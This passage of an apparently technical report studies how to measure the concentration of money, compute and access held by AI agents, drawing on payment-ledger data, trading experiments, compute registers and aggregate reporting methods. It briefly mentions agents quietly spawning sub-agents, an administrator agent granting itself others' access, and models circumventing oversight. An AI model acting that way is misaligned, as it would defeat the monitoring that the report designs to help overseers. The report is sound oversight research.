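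The largest linked group, which advertises under the name lnpay, started with $10,000 from its funder. Its 337 wallets then made 31.6 million payments, worth $415,765, to a single hub, which returned $408,848 to the funder. A monitor that counted receipts as wealth would have credited the hub with about 42 times the initial funding, even though all but $6,917 of the receipts had gone back to the funder.

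These are not payments between independent parties, but Ling and colleagues don't accuse lnpay of fraud. A payment company might do its own bookkeeping this way while serving real customers elsewhere.

Operators have a reason to inflate the number of payments, because public rankings order services by that number, and inflating it costs them almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments incurred about $355,583 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, is $142,996. Facilitators paid these fees. On January 1, 2026, the dominant facilitator began charging for each payment, and the daily number of payments dropped by about 684,000. Some large groups were winding down within days of that date, so the charge may not have caused the whole drop.

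### What a monitor would have concluded

After linked wallets are merged, three operators account for more than half of the payments on Base: lnpay (23.1%), a service called t54 (21.7%) and the self-paying wallets (20.1%). Without merging, it takes 112 wallets to reach just over half, which would have suggested to a monitor that no small group dominated. However, the self-paying wallets were active for only about two weeks, and lnpay's surge began after they had stopped. The coefficient of 3 therefore covers operators that may never have been the three largest at the same time, so a monitor should calculate it month by month.

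Counted by address, the relayers would have looked even more competitive, with an HHI of 292 across 129 addresses, equivalent to about 34 equal firms. But the relayers ranked 4th to 12th each submitted between 3.24% and 3.26% of payments. Such equal shares suggest one company spreading its traffic evenly across several addresses, since independent firms would hardly end up so close. Grouping the addresses by facilitator gives an HHI of about 4,445, with Coinbase alone submitting 63.5% of payments. Most payments therefore depended on one company to submit them, but this does not mean that Coinbase held the agents' money, because a facilitator only forwards payments.

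The Gini coefficient of payments per payer was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.93 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.97 in the second. Judged by this figure alone, concentration eased and then rose again, but the monthly number of payers suggests a very different trend.

| Month | Active payers | Payments per payer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 |
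| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 |

As the Gini fell, the number of payers also fell, and by January it was 92% lower than in October, so payments had not spread to more people. The Gini can fall when the largest payers stop or when thousands of one-time payers disappear. Its later rise is also hard to interpret. Part of it may be due to one payer that, in June, began paying one recipient so often that the daily number of payments rose by about 395,000.

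The census is more informative about how agents get their money. Almost all addresses either only pay or only receive. If agents earned income from one another and spent it, many addresses would do both. Most paying wallets probably depend on deposits from their owners, so the size of a wallet's budget is a poor measure of its past success.

Few sellers earned much. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 resources on Base, which shared only 811 receiving addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, with median lifetime revenue of $3.96, and 249 had earned at least $10. Even if all 249 were agents, a test of whether larger sellers grow faster would have a small sample.

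### How many payers are agents

A scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, therefore estimated a range for the agents' share. Hodge works at TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, which identified $52.7 million in x402 payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.62 million, to which Hodge applied two tests:

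- The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount.
- The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer must either appear in a public agent registry or have paid more than one seller.

The agents' share is 7.5%, or about $1.9 million, under the permissive test and 0.6%, or about $154,000, under the strict test. Hodge estimates that agents moved about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

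Both tests rely on agents trying different services at different prices. Hodge acknowledges that an agent with one job that always pays the same service the same price would look like a script and be excluded. The true share could therefore be above 7.5%. The screens may also miss some internal payments, because a seller with ten buyers passes even if one operator controls all ten. The lnpay hub, with its 337 linked wallets, would satisfy that rule.

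Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity follows a daily cycle, on a scale where 0 means the same rate at every hour. The median was 0.08 for wallets that made fictitious payments, 0.12 for those in linked groups, and 0.79 for customers of advertised services. The customers' payments, which are the most likely to be genuine, thus seem to follow a person's waking hours. Agents could still be making them, since an agent that works on a person's requests would be busiest when that person is awake.

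Totals vary with the adjustment method. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since launch at about $15.0 million, across 109.6 million transactions. None of these totals measures how much money agents hold.

### Deposits and retention

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports October 2026 findings from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, on how people fund the wallets. The number of payments on Base had passed 138 million, and more than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About two-thirds of new wallets now spend within an hour of receiving money. Around 90% of "qualifying active wallets" received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier.

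These findings cover deposits and spending, not balances, but they matter for measuring balances. A wallet that spends within the hour can hold a large balance at noon and nothing at one o'clock, so a single daily snapshot would contain a lot of temporary variation. And if most active wallets get a new deposit every month, owners' deposits could easily exceed anything the agents earn, so a growth regression that ignored deposits would mainly measure how owners set budgets.

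The fall from 73 days to 18 minutes may reflect a change in the kinds of wallets being used, rather than people using the same kind sooner. Someone who tries x402 with an old cryptocurrency wallet may have made the first deposit months earlier, while someone who opens a wallet for an agent will probably use it at once. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, an earlier account of Chainalysis's work, describes x402 as still dominated by people already familiar with cryptocurrency but possibly drawing in newcomers.

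High retention is also weak evidence of real use, because operators set up the wallets in fictitious or internal payment networks to run for a long time. In Ling and colleagues' data, about 2% of these wallets were active on only one day, compared with 6% of the customers of advertised services and 73% of all payers. Chainalysis's figures may well include such wallets, since its total is close to Ling and colleagues' unscreened count.

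### Registered identities and active wallets

Registers under the ERC-8004 standard could in principle show which wallets belong to agents. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains on August 3, 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 61.6% of them, Base 10.5% and Ethereum 7.5%.

Jin and colleagues checked wallets only for identities that advertise a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. There were 20,922 of these. They drew random samples on Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain, the three networks with the most such identities. The 746 sampled identities led to 605 different wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between January 1 and August 1, 2026.

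| Network | Identities with an MCP service | Wallets sampled | Active wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celo | 8,578 | 188 | 76 (40%) |
| Base | 4,364 | 184 | 157 (85%) |
| BNB Smart Chain | 3,527 | 233 | 212 (91%) |

The study therefore tied active wallets to only about one in a thousand registered identities. If the sample rates held for all MCP publishers on the three networks, roughly 10,000 identities would have an active wallet, or less than 3% of the register. That estimate is rough because several identities can share a wallet. Nobody in the study checked the other 370,000 identities, so they could be active or not.

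Even a match with an active wallet is weak evidence that an agent holds money. Jin and colleagues used the owner's address when an identity had no agent wallet on record, and that address may hold the owner's personal savings. They also counted a wallet as active after one transaction, whatever its balance. About 15% of the transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges, 23% were simple transfers, and 52% were calls to programs that the researchers couldn't classify.

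### Agent treasuries

Some projects publish the address of a treasury that their agent is supposed to trade with. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, studied the profits of 11 such treasuries on Solana and the returns of people who bought the projects' tokens. They report peak holdings for seven of the 11 and for three treasuries on Base.

| Treasury | Peak holdings |
|---|---|
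| ai16z / Eliza | $22,963,939 |
| TOPKEK | $1,446,523 |
| kotopia | $1,065,964 |
| Big PharmAI | $694,838 |
| bAInance Labs | $691,561 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $171,956 |
| ICM | $152,874 |
| Vader AI | $27,470 |
| Ribbita | $25,317 |
| Axelrod | $2,244 |

These figures give the largest treasury 84% of the total, a Gini of 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.9 for ten holders, and an HHI of about 7,160. But each figure is the treasury's own peak, and the peaks may have come on different days, so these statistics may not describe the distribution at any one time.

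Balances also changed greatly. The Eliza treasury fell from almost $23 million at its peak to $138,957 on November 30, 2025. Yu and colleagues list three tokens as its main holdings, including the project's own. Agents' tokens fell by 93% on average from their highs, so falling prices could account for most of the loss. An HHI based on dollar values would have reflected the prices of a few tokens more than the agents' actions.

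Yu and colleagues put the treasuries' combined profit at $34.3 million at the end of February 2026, but this figure does not measure how much the treasuries held. It includes gains on tokens they had already disposed of as well as gains on tokens they still held. The calculation also treats any daily fall in a token balance as a sale at that day's price, so a withdrawal of tokens worth more than the treasury had paid for them would count as a profitable sale.

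The paper does not establish who could make such a withdrawal. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software had acted alone or a person had signed the transactions for the most transparent agents in their wider survey. Identifiable teams or token-holder organisations operated all ten agents in that survey, so people may well have held the power to withdraw. ElizaOS, the framework behind seven of the treasuries in the table, includes trading only as an optional add-on, and its developers told the researchers that language models cannot trade well without human insight.

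The paper also reports that the top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains. These wallets belonged to people and companies that held the agents' tokens, not to the agents. A token's market value can also differ greatly from the value of what its agent controls. The Eliza token's market value peaked at $2.7 billion, about 118 times the treasury's peak value.

### A 21-day trading experiment with real money

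The clearest example of agent-held money comes from DX Terminal Pro, a trading event on Base. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report that users put more than 5,000 ETH, the currency of Ethereum, into 3,505 vaults. Each vault had one agent, which traded for up to 21 days and chose among 12 newly created tokens. Together the agents traded about $20 million. Barton and colleagues belong to the group that ran the event.

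The event separated the powers over each vault:

- The agent decided every ordinary purchase and sale. It could only swap one permitted token for another, so it could not withdraw money or send it elsewhere.
- The owner could add money, withdraw ETH that the agent had not invested, change the agent's instructions, pause it or force it to sell. The owner could not pick individual trades.

All the money in a vault was therefore agent-held, but the owner decided how long it stayed there.

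The average vault received just over 1.4 ETH, but Barton and colleagues do not report how balances varied, so readers cannot calculate a Gini, an HHI or a top share from the paper. They report results only in part. Among 87 owners who set up their agents carefully through the menus and never used chat, 41% ended with more than they had put in, the highest proportion in any active group.

The underlying records could support a much better analysis. The system stored a snapshot of each vault's portfolio whenever its agent made a decision, and the vaults' transactions are public. Every agent also ran on the same model, so differences in model ability could not explain why some vaults grew faster. With 3,505 vaults, the growth regression could detect a slope of 0.05 even with monthly noise of 0.6, provided the starting balances were as widely spread as in the ten-account example and the vaults'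 luck was independent.

On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within one hour. The prices of a few tokens therefore determined the results of many vaults at once, so the usual standard error, which assumes independence, would be much too small.

The rules of the event could also have reduced any advantage of larger vaults. An agent could spend only 0.01 ETH per purchase on a newly launched token, with the limit rising every five minutes until it disappeared after 50 minutes. The limit would hardly affect a vault with 0.05 ETH, but a vault with 50 ETH could invest only a tiny fraction of its money early on. Even if the slope in this event were near zero, size could still give an advantage in markets without such limits.

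### What payment companies can see

Public ledgers cover only part of agents' spending. Hodge lists three payment standards besides x402. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorised an agent's purchase, ACP from OpenAI and Stripe lets people buy from merchants inside a conversation with an assistant, and the third is the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo. Of the four, only x402 has its full volume directly visible on a blockchain. According to Visa, the Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, in spring 2026.

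Companies that hold money for customers also have information about x402 payments that is not on the ledger. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, an agent can spend from a managed wallet that belongs to a specific person and has a limit for each session, according to BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain infrastructure company. Coinbase or Stripe's Privy provides the wallet, and the user can fund it with a debit card. To enforce the limit, someone has to keep a record of it and of who owns the wallet.

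| Fact | Public ledger | Bank, card company or custodial wallet provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An address | Usually a verified person or company |
| Accounts with the same customer | Only inferred from payment patterns | Known within that provider |
| Balance | Visible for a separate wallet, but not for one customer's part of a pooled wallet | Known for each customer |
| Source of a deposit | The sending address | Often a named bank account or card |
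| Spending limit | Visible only if the wallet's own program enforces it | Known if the provider enforces it |
| Refused payments | Mostly absent | Recorded with the attempt |
| Refunds and disputes | At most a separate transfer | Linked to the original payment |

Each provider still sees only its own customers. An operator with one wallet at Coinbase and another at Stripe would look like two customers unless the companies compared records. A provider may also not know that an agent is making a payment. If someone gives an agent an ordinary card number, the agent's purchases may look to the card company like any other online purchase.

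Providers can also miss a pattern in data they already have. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to reach most value limits but too numerous for rules designed around human customers. A review of payments above $1,000 would miss an agent that spends $5,000 in one-cent payments.

### The minimum record

A monitor needs seven things for each account.

| Field | What to record | Error if it is missing |
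|---|---|---|
| Holder | A permanent code for the account | The monitor cannot compare the same account at two dates |
| Controller | Who operates the agent, who can withdraw the money, and the evidence for both | Splitting money between accounts looks like falling concentration |
| Balance | The quantity and price of each asset at fixed times | Frequent payments look like wealth, and price changes look like growth |
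| Inflows by source | Owner deposits, customer payments, trading income and transfers from linked accounts | Deposits look like earnings |
| Outflows | Purchases, fees, owner withdrawals and transfers to linked accounts | A withdrawal looks like a loss |
| Spending authority | What the agent can do without new approval, including limits, permitted recipients and expiry dates | The owner's whole bank balance may count as agent-held |
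| Opening and closing dates | When the account opened and closed, and where any remaining money went | The data include only survivors, and age looks like an advantage of size |

Each change in an agent's spending authority also needs a recorded date, because an owner might raise the agent's limit from $100 to $10,000 without moving any money.

The entries for balances and flows also check one another:

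end balance = start balance + inflows − outflows + change in value of assets held

If the two sides differ, the monitor has missed a transfer or used a wrong price. The equation does not detect mislabeled transfers, such as an owner's deposit disguised as a customer's payment.

In the ten-account example, account 1 grew from $120 to $151. Suppose its record showed $40 from customers, $25 from its owner, $34 in spending and no change in asset values. The record matches the balances, since 120 + 40 + 25 − 34 = 151. Growth is 26% when calculated from the balances alone, but the formula for growth net of deposits gives $6 ÷ $132.50, or 4.5%.

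## Data on the compute and access that agents hold

No public ledger shows how much compute an agent controls. Cloud companies, AI developers and the businesses that run agents have the relevant records, but most identify a customer or user account rather than an agent. Access is harder to measure than compute because it has no natural unit.

### How an agent comes to control compute

An operator can give an agent a credential for a cloud account with a spending limit, and the agent can rent machines up to that limit. A company can give an agent part of its computer cluster, as it would for a research team. An agent can also buy credits and pay for each call to a model that runs on someone else's machines.

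Finally, an agent may be allowed to start other agents, which use their own compute. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that an agent could call copies of itself or train another model, and that nobody has a method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

If a cloud account allows an agent 100 machines but a human must approve any request for more than eight, the agent holds only eight.

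A monitor can count compute twice when an agent shares it with sub-agents. If a parent agent with 1,000 hours of compute gives 100 hours to each of five sub-agents, a monitor that adds the parent's original budget to the five allotments gets 1,500 hours, although only 1,000 exist. If the parent can take the hours back at any time, all 1,000 belong in the parent's entry.

### Capacity held and hours used

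Capacity is the number of chips an agent can use at a given time. Usage is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. An agent that runs eight AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations) throughout a 30-day month uses 5,760 accelerator-hours. Another agent that rents 1,000 accelerators for 5.76 hours uses the same amount, but it has 125 times the first agent's capacity during those hours and none for the rest of the month.

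A monitor should record both total compute and the rate of use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for large training runs, because a developer could stay below a limit on total compute by splitting one job among several cloud providers, but the rate of use at each provider would still look suspicious.

There are two ways to estimate how much compute a customer uses. The first multiplies the peak speed of the customer's allocated chips by the time available and an assumed rate of use. The second uses measurements, such as readings from counters inside the chips, memory traffic or power consumption. Allocation is closer than usage to what an agent holds, since an agent that leaves 90% of its chips idle could start using them at any moment.

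An agent cannot save an unused hour of compute as it can save money. Its compute balance is its current capacity plus any reserved hours or prepaid credits, and this grows only if the agent earns money, wins a larger allotment or receives more from its owner. A growth regression should compare these holdings at two dates. Hours used are less suitable because an agent that finishes a large job in March will use less compute in April even if it still holds as much.

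### A common unit

Chips differ greatly in speed, so hours of use on different chips are not comparable. Epoch AI, a research group, converts chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their maximum rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. It cautions that the conversion is approximate because chips have different strengths and weaknesses.

Compute can instead be measured by its cost at market price. Suppose an H100 rents for $3.00 an hour, and an older chip with 40% of its speed rents for $1.60.

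| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | H100 | Older chip |
| Hours used | 200 | 400 |
| H100-equivalent hours | 200 × 1 = 200 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 |
| Cost at market price | 200 × $3.00 = $600 | 400 × $1.60 = $640 |

Agent B used more hours and more money, but Agent A had more computing power. H100-equivalent hours are better for comparing how much agents can compute. Cost is more practical when some agents rent chips and others pay per model call, since the buyer of a call rarely knows which chip handled it. At $3.00 per H100-equivalent hour, $30 of model calls converts to ten hours, although the price of a call also covers the seller's other costs and profit.

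An internal allotment of compute has no bill, so a monitor has to value it at the market rental price. As with tokens, the monitor should use the same prices at both dates.

### Compute that companies own

The best public figures on compute are for companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total.

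The rise of eight percentage points in under two years is in compute owned by companies, not AI agents, though a monitor would look for a similar rise among agents. Much of this compute is for rent, so the owner and the user are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models), but these also cover companies rather than individual agents.

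Figures on chip ownership set, at most, an upper limit on the compute that agents hold. A company with a million chips would have the same ownership figures whether it gave one chip to each of a million agents, put a single agent in charge of all of them, or let no agent control any. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data centres at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, based on the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Agents could not have held more than that in those data centres.

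Small changes in the ownership shares are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia chips by combining Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending, so a revised estimate can change a company's share even if the company bought no chips.

### Why permissions do not add up

Access includes credentials, permissions, rate limits (the number of requests a service accepts in a given time) and reputation scores. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that can each read one folder, and one agent with an administrator credential that lets it create accounts and change permissions. The administrator agent holds only one of the 1,001 credentials, but it could give itself all the access the other agents have.

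Access also differs from money in that giving a second agent the password to a database takes nothing away from the first. Permissions therefore have no fixed total to divide into shares, and an HHI of permissions would mean little. The combination of permissions an agent holds also matters. For example, an agent could leak customer records on its own only if it can both read them and send email outside the company.

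A monitor can list the most consequential powers, such as moving money, creating accounts or changing live software, and count the agents that can exercise each one without approval. If the number of agents that can move money falls from 40 to three, that power has become more concentrated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar permission lists for AI companies, showing which actions need human review. It warns that written permissions may differ from practice because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without checking them. Counting the actions that agents took without review would help to reveal such differences.

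Another useful measure is reach, the number of different systems an agent can get into with all its credentials. Suppose a company has ten systems. Agents A and B can each reach the same five, and agent C can reach two others. Adding the figures for A and B gives ten, but together they reach only five systems. The smallest number of agents that can together reach more than half of the systems is a rough equivalent of the Nakamoto coefficient. In this example it is two, because A and C together reach seven.

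A monitor can sum agents' rate limits within one service but not across services, because 1,000 weather requests are not equivalent to 1,000 trading orders. Reputation scores usually only rank agents, so an agent rated 4.8 is not twice as reputable as one rated 2.4. A monitor would do better to measure the share of new work that goes to the highest-rated agents.

### Records at cloud providers and developers

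Cloud providers already know, from billing, which hardware each customer requested and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard for customers to falsify. Providers also collect data on power and network traffic, but they normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. They could list compute by customer today, but they could not tell how many agents share an account or whether an agent rented the machines.

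Technical traces are unlikely to fill this gap. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy on research data, but they expect real workloads to be more varied and say a 5% error rate may be too high. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could only separate training from inference, so it could not tell an agent from an ordinary chatbot, since both use inference. Their proposals also exclude companies that sell access to ready-made models, which agents pay per call.

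Separate credentials for each agent would be more useful. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, the main approach is to treat agents as workloads (running programs) and give each one an identity document. A cloud provider that recorded this identity on its bills could add up each agent's compute hours.

Companies that run agents for customers can see more, because every input and output passes through their systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests logging how long an agent runs and how much compute it uses, and flagging agents that use a lot of compute or run many sub-agents. However, some business customers pay for services that keep no logs or keep them only briefly. Google's kept them for 72 hours at the time of the paper. To compare an agent's usage across months, a developer would need a separate usage record that omits the content of the agent's work.

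AI developers also run agents for their own use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that they report how they divide compute among training, experiments, outside customers and internal inference, which includes coding and research agents. It rates this fairly feasible because companies already track compute closely to control costs. The figure for internal inference would approximate the total compute that internal agents use, but it would not show how unequally that compute is divided among them.

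The same paper suggests using human researchers' compute budgets as one indicator of performance, which comes closer to a measure of inequality. Those budgets could become more unequal if AI tools help some researchers much more than others. With a list of agents' budgets, a monitor could make the same comparison among agents.

### Registers and agent identifiers

Some businesses can now see what their agents can reach. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that, from June, its Defender security software would map each agent to the devices it runs on, the tool servers set up for it, its identities and the cloud resources those identities can reach. This is the information needed to measure reach. Microsoft also offers a system that gives agents identities with owners and human sponsors, and can transfer sponsorship automatically when a sponsor leaves. A monitor could use these records to identify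 who is responsible for an agent, but each covers only one organisation.

Tracking an agent across organisations would require a shared identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for each "instance", roughly a single chat session or running copy. The identifier would link an instance to the one that created it and to any it created. API tokens cannot do this because they identify a user or device to one service.

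Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents, each with 200 hours of compute at a different cloud provider. The providers' token records would show three unrelated holders, while linked identifiers would show one family of agents with 600 hours in total.

However, an instance is too short-lived for measuring growth. An agent that starts a new session every day would have 30 identifiers in a month, and none would last the whole month. A monitor needs a permanent code for the agent's account, with the instance identifiers recorded under it. Users can break the link between sessions by copying the contents of an old session into a new one, or avoid identifiers by running agents on their own hardware.

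*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates that state which tools an agent can use and how much autonomy it has. It also proposes separate channels for agents' requests, which would let a service measure and limit agent traffic. But certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. The paper cites the example of TrustARC, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and whose certified sites were less trustworthy than others.

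### What the law requires

A 2023 US executive order would have made cloud providers report very large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The reports would have provided little data on agents anyway, because the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was far more compute than an ordinary agent has.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer can meet this requirement without reporting how much compute any agent controls. The paper also notes that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used to train certain models, but this does not cover the resources held by agents that run on those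 models.

### Objections to reporting

Companies have good reason to keep breakdowns of their compute secret, because these show competitors the size of their resources and their priorities. Many leading developers stopped disclosing even their training compute in 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore recommends that governments collect such data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

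Surveillance is a more serious objection. If people use agents for most of their affairs, records of the agents' activities will also document those people's lives. A few cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers could amount to monitoring much of society. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests giving each recipient the least detail it needs: totals where possible, records without names where necessary, and names only for a specific reason. Differential privacy can also add random noise to the totals to hide whether any one person is in the data.

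A reporting threshold based on size would spare small operators the cost of reporting. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. A similar rule for compute would reveal large holders who spread it over several cloud providers. But it would omit the small holders whose growth a monitor needs for comparison, and a holder that grew past the threshold would look like a new one.

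### What survives coarse reporting

An industry-wide total shows whether agents' compute is growing, but not how it is divided among them. Reports by size class can show much more of that division. In the ten-account example, we can treat the balances as H100-equivalent hours and group the accounts by their size at date 1.

| Size at date 1 | Accounts | Total at date 1 | Same accounts at date 2 | Growth |
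|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 4 | 57 | 58 | 2% |
| 20 to 39 | 3 | 74 | 80 | 8% |
| 40 to 79 | 2 | 100 | 115 | 15% |
| 80 to 159 | 1 | 120 | 151 | 26% |

At date 2, every account is still in the same class, so a report that gave only the number of accounts in each class would show no change, even though the larger accounts had grown much faster.

A monitor can detect the pattern from class totals. If it assumes that all accounts in a class are equal, it estimates that the Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.44 (the true rise is from 0.42 to 0.46) and that the HHI rises from 1,789 to 1,984 (the true rise is from 1,810 to 2,009). Regressing each class's log growth on the log of its average starting size, weighted by the number of accounts, gives a growth slope of 0.099, almost equal to the true slope of 0.100.

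A monitor can estimate the growth slope from the totals only if providers follow the same holders from date 1 to date 2, as in the last two columns. Closed accounts then count as zero at date 2, which avoids survivorship bias. The totals do not show how much growth varies within each class, so providers would also have to report that variation for a monitor to calculate a standard error.

Keeping holdings secret conflicts most directly with measuring the largest holders. The top class contains one account, so publishing the class total reveals that account's holdings. Merging the top two classes hides them, but the estimated HHI then rises by only 104 points instead of 199. Differential privacy also makes the HHI less accurate, because the noise added to a total has to be roughly as large as the largest holding it hides, and that holding affects the HHI most.

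Providers can report some statistics exactly without listing individual holders. For the HHI, each provider needs to report only the sum of its balances and the sum of their squares. Suppose accounts 1, 2, 6, 8 and 10 are at one provider, with sums of 227 and 18,769, and the rest are at another, with sums of 124 and 3,534. Together they give

HHI = 10,000 × (18,769 + 3,534) ÷ (227 + 124)² = 1,810

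This matches the figure from the full list. The figure would be too low if one holder had accounts at both providers. A provider with only two holders should not publish these sums, because anyone could use them to calculate both balances.

The Hill estimate of the tail exponent also needs only two numbers from each provider: the number of holders above a common threshold, and the sum of the log ratios of their balances to that threshold. Top shares require more detailed data, because two providers' separate top-four totals do not show which four holders are largest overall. A trusted body would need the individual balances of the four largest holders at each provider.

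Counts of powers remain useful when aggregated. A company could report that three of its agents can change live software without review, and a regulator could add up such counts across companies without learning which agents they are. Totals for reach cannot simply be added, because they do not show how much two agents' reach overlaps. Each company would have to calculate the joint reach of its agents and publish only the result.

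## Which statistic moves first, and when to raise an alarm

Suppose growth on a platform has been proportional for a year and then becomes faster than proportional, with a growth slope of 0.10 a month. The slope reaches its new value in the first month because it measures growth directly. The top shares, the HHI and the Gini coefficient depend on accumulated balances, so they rise a little each month for as long as the slope stays positive. The tail exponent usually moves last, partly because it is hard to estimate.

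### One period on the ten accounts

In the ten-account example, the statistics change only slightly in the first month. The table lists each change next to the approximate standard deviation of the changes that luck alone would produce, assuming that random changes in each log balance have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Statistic | Date 1 | Date 2 | Change | Luck | Change ÷ luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
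| Growth slope | 0 (before the change) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Top-1 share | 34.2% | 37.4% | 3.2 points | 7 points | 0.4 |
| HHI | 1,810 | 2,009 | 199 | 350 | 0.6 |
| Gini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Tail exponent, corrected for bias | 1.01 | 0.92 | −0.09 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The figure of 0.5 for the tail exponent is probably too high, because it is based on treating the two dates as separate samples. A change normally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so a single period is not enough to establish a change in any of these measures.

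The Gini does slightly better than the HHI here because it draws on all ten accounts, while the HHI depends mostly on account 1. On a real platform, the Gini is likely to be slower, because empty accounts mask growth in the Gini but not in the HHI. If the platform already had 90 empty accounts beside the ten funded ones, ten more empty sign-ups would raise the Gini by 0.005, slightly more than the month's growth would.

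Another advantage of the slope is that luck alone leaves it at zero on average. Luck of this size would raise the HHI by about 80 points in an average month, so a rise in the HHI is informative only when compared with a baseline.

Even a slope of zero can be a warning. According to *A Statistical Model of Inequality* (2016), a wealth distribution stays stable only if the wealthiest households' wealth grows strictly more slowly than that of the less wealthy, even if the wealthiest are more skilled. If the slope rises from −0.10 to zero, slower growth among the largest balances therefore no longer limits how far balances spread, although account closures and openings still may.

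### Why tails can adjust slowly

Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, asked how quickly the tail of the income distribution responds when the economy changes. In their basic model, each worker's log income drifts at a rate μ and receives random shocks with variance σ² a year. Workers retire at a rate δ, and new ones with starting incomes replace them. Retirement keeps the spread from growing forever, and the incomes settle into a Pareto tail whose exponent solves

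½ × σ² × alpha² + μ × alpha − δ = 0

Faster growth or larger shocks lower alpha in the long run. The distribution as a whole approaches its new shape at the rate δ, so the remaining distance has a half-life of ln 2 ÷ δ, or about 20 years if careers average 30 years. The top adjusts more slowly. With realistic shocks, average income has a half-life of about 40 years, and measures that give the most weight to the top have half-lives of about 100. When Gabaix and colleagues simulated an increase in the variance of shocks from 0.01 to 0.025 in 1973, top incomes in the model rose far less than American top incomes actually did.

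A version without random shocks shows why the tail lags. Suppose agent accounts open with $100 and grow by 5% a month, while a tenth of accounts close each month and new ones replace them. With continuous compounding, alpha is 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2. If growth then rises to 6.7% a month for every account, alpha will eventually fall to 1.5.

Existing accounts all gain the same extra percentage, so the ratios between their balances do not change. Only accounts that open later follow the new pattern, and they start out smallest. After 23 months, the richest tenth still consists entirely of older accounts, but its share of the money has risen from 31.6% to 36.6%. A monitor that fitted alpha to this group would have shown no change in that time, because alpha is still 2. The growth slope would also have correctly stayed at zero, because size gave no advantage.

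The delay depends on how often accounts turn over. If a tenth close each month, the half-life for the whole distribution is about seven months, so tails on agent platforms could adjust much faster than the tail of the income distribution.

Gabaix and colleagues describe two additions to the model that make the tail of the distribution change faster. The first, type dependence, lets some people grow much faster than others for a while. They simulated a rise of eight percentage points in the growth rate of a fast-growing group, whose members stayed in it for six years on average, and reproduced the rapid rise in American top inequality. A group of agents that gained early access to a much better AI model might have a similar effect.

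The second addition is scale dependence, in which a shock changes high incomes by a larger percentage than low ones. A shock that multiplies every log income by 1.1 immediately divides alpha by 1.1, as the growth rule does for the ten accounts. In such cases the true exponent changes as soon as the slope does, and its change is the last to be detected only because estimates of the exponent are so noisy.

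Kasa and Lei's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Dynamics of Inequality* offers a reason growth might rise with wealth. In their model, wealthy people put a larger fraction of their money into uncertain assets with higher average returns, which increases inequality and makes it adjust faster.

If a well-measured fall in alpha happens faster than accounts turn over, and prices and deposits cannot explain it, ordinary random growth is therefore an unlikely cause.

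### Rising variance and autocorrelation

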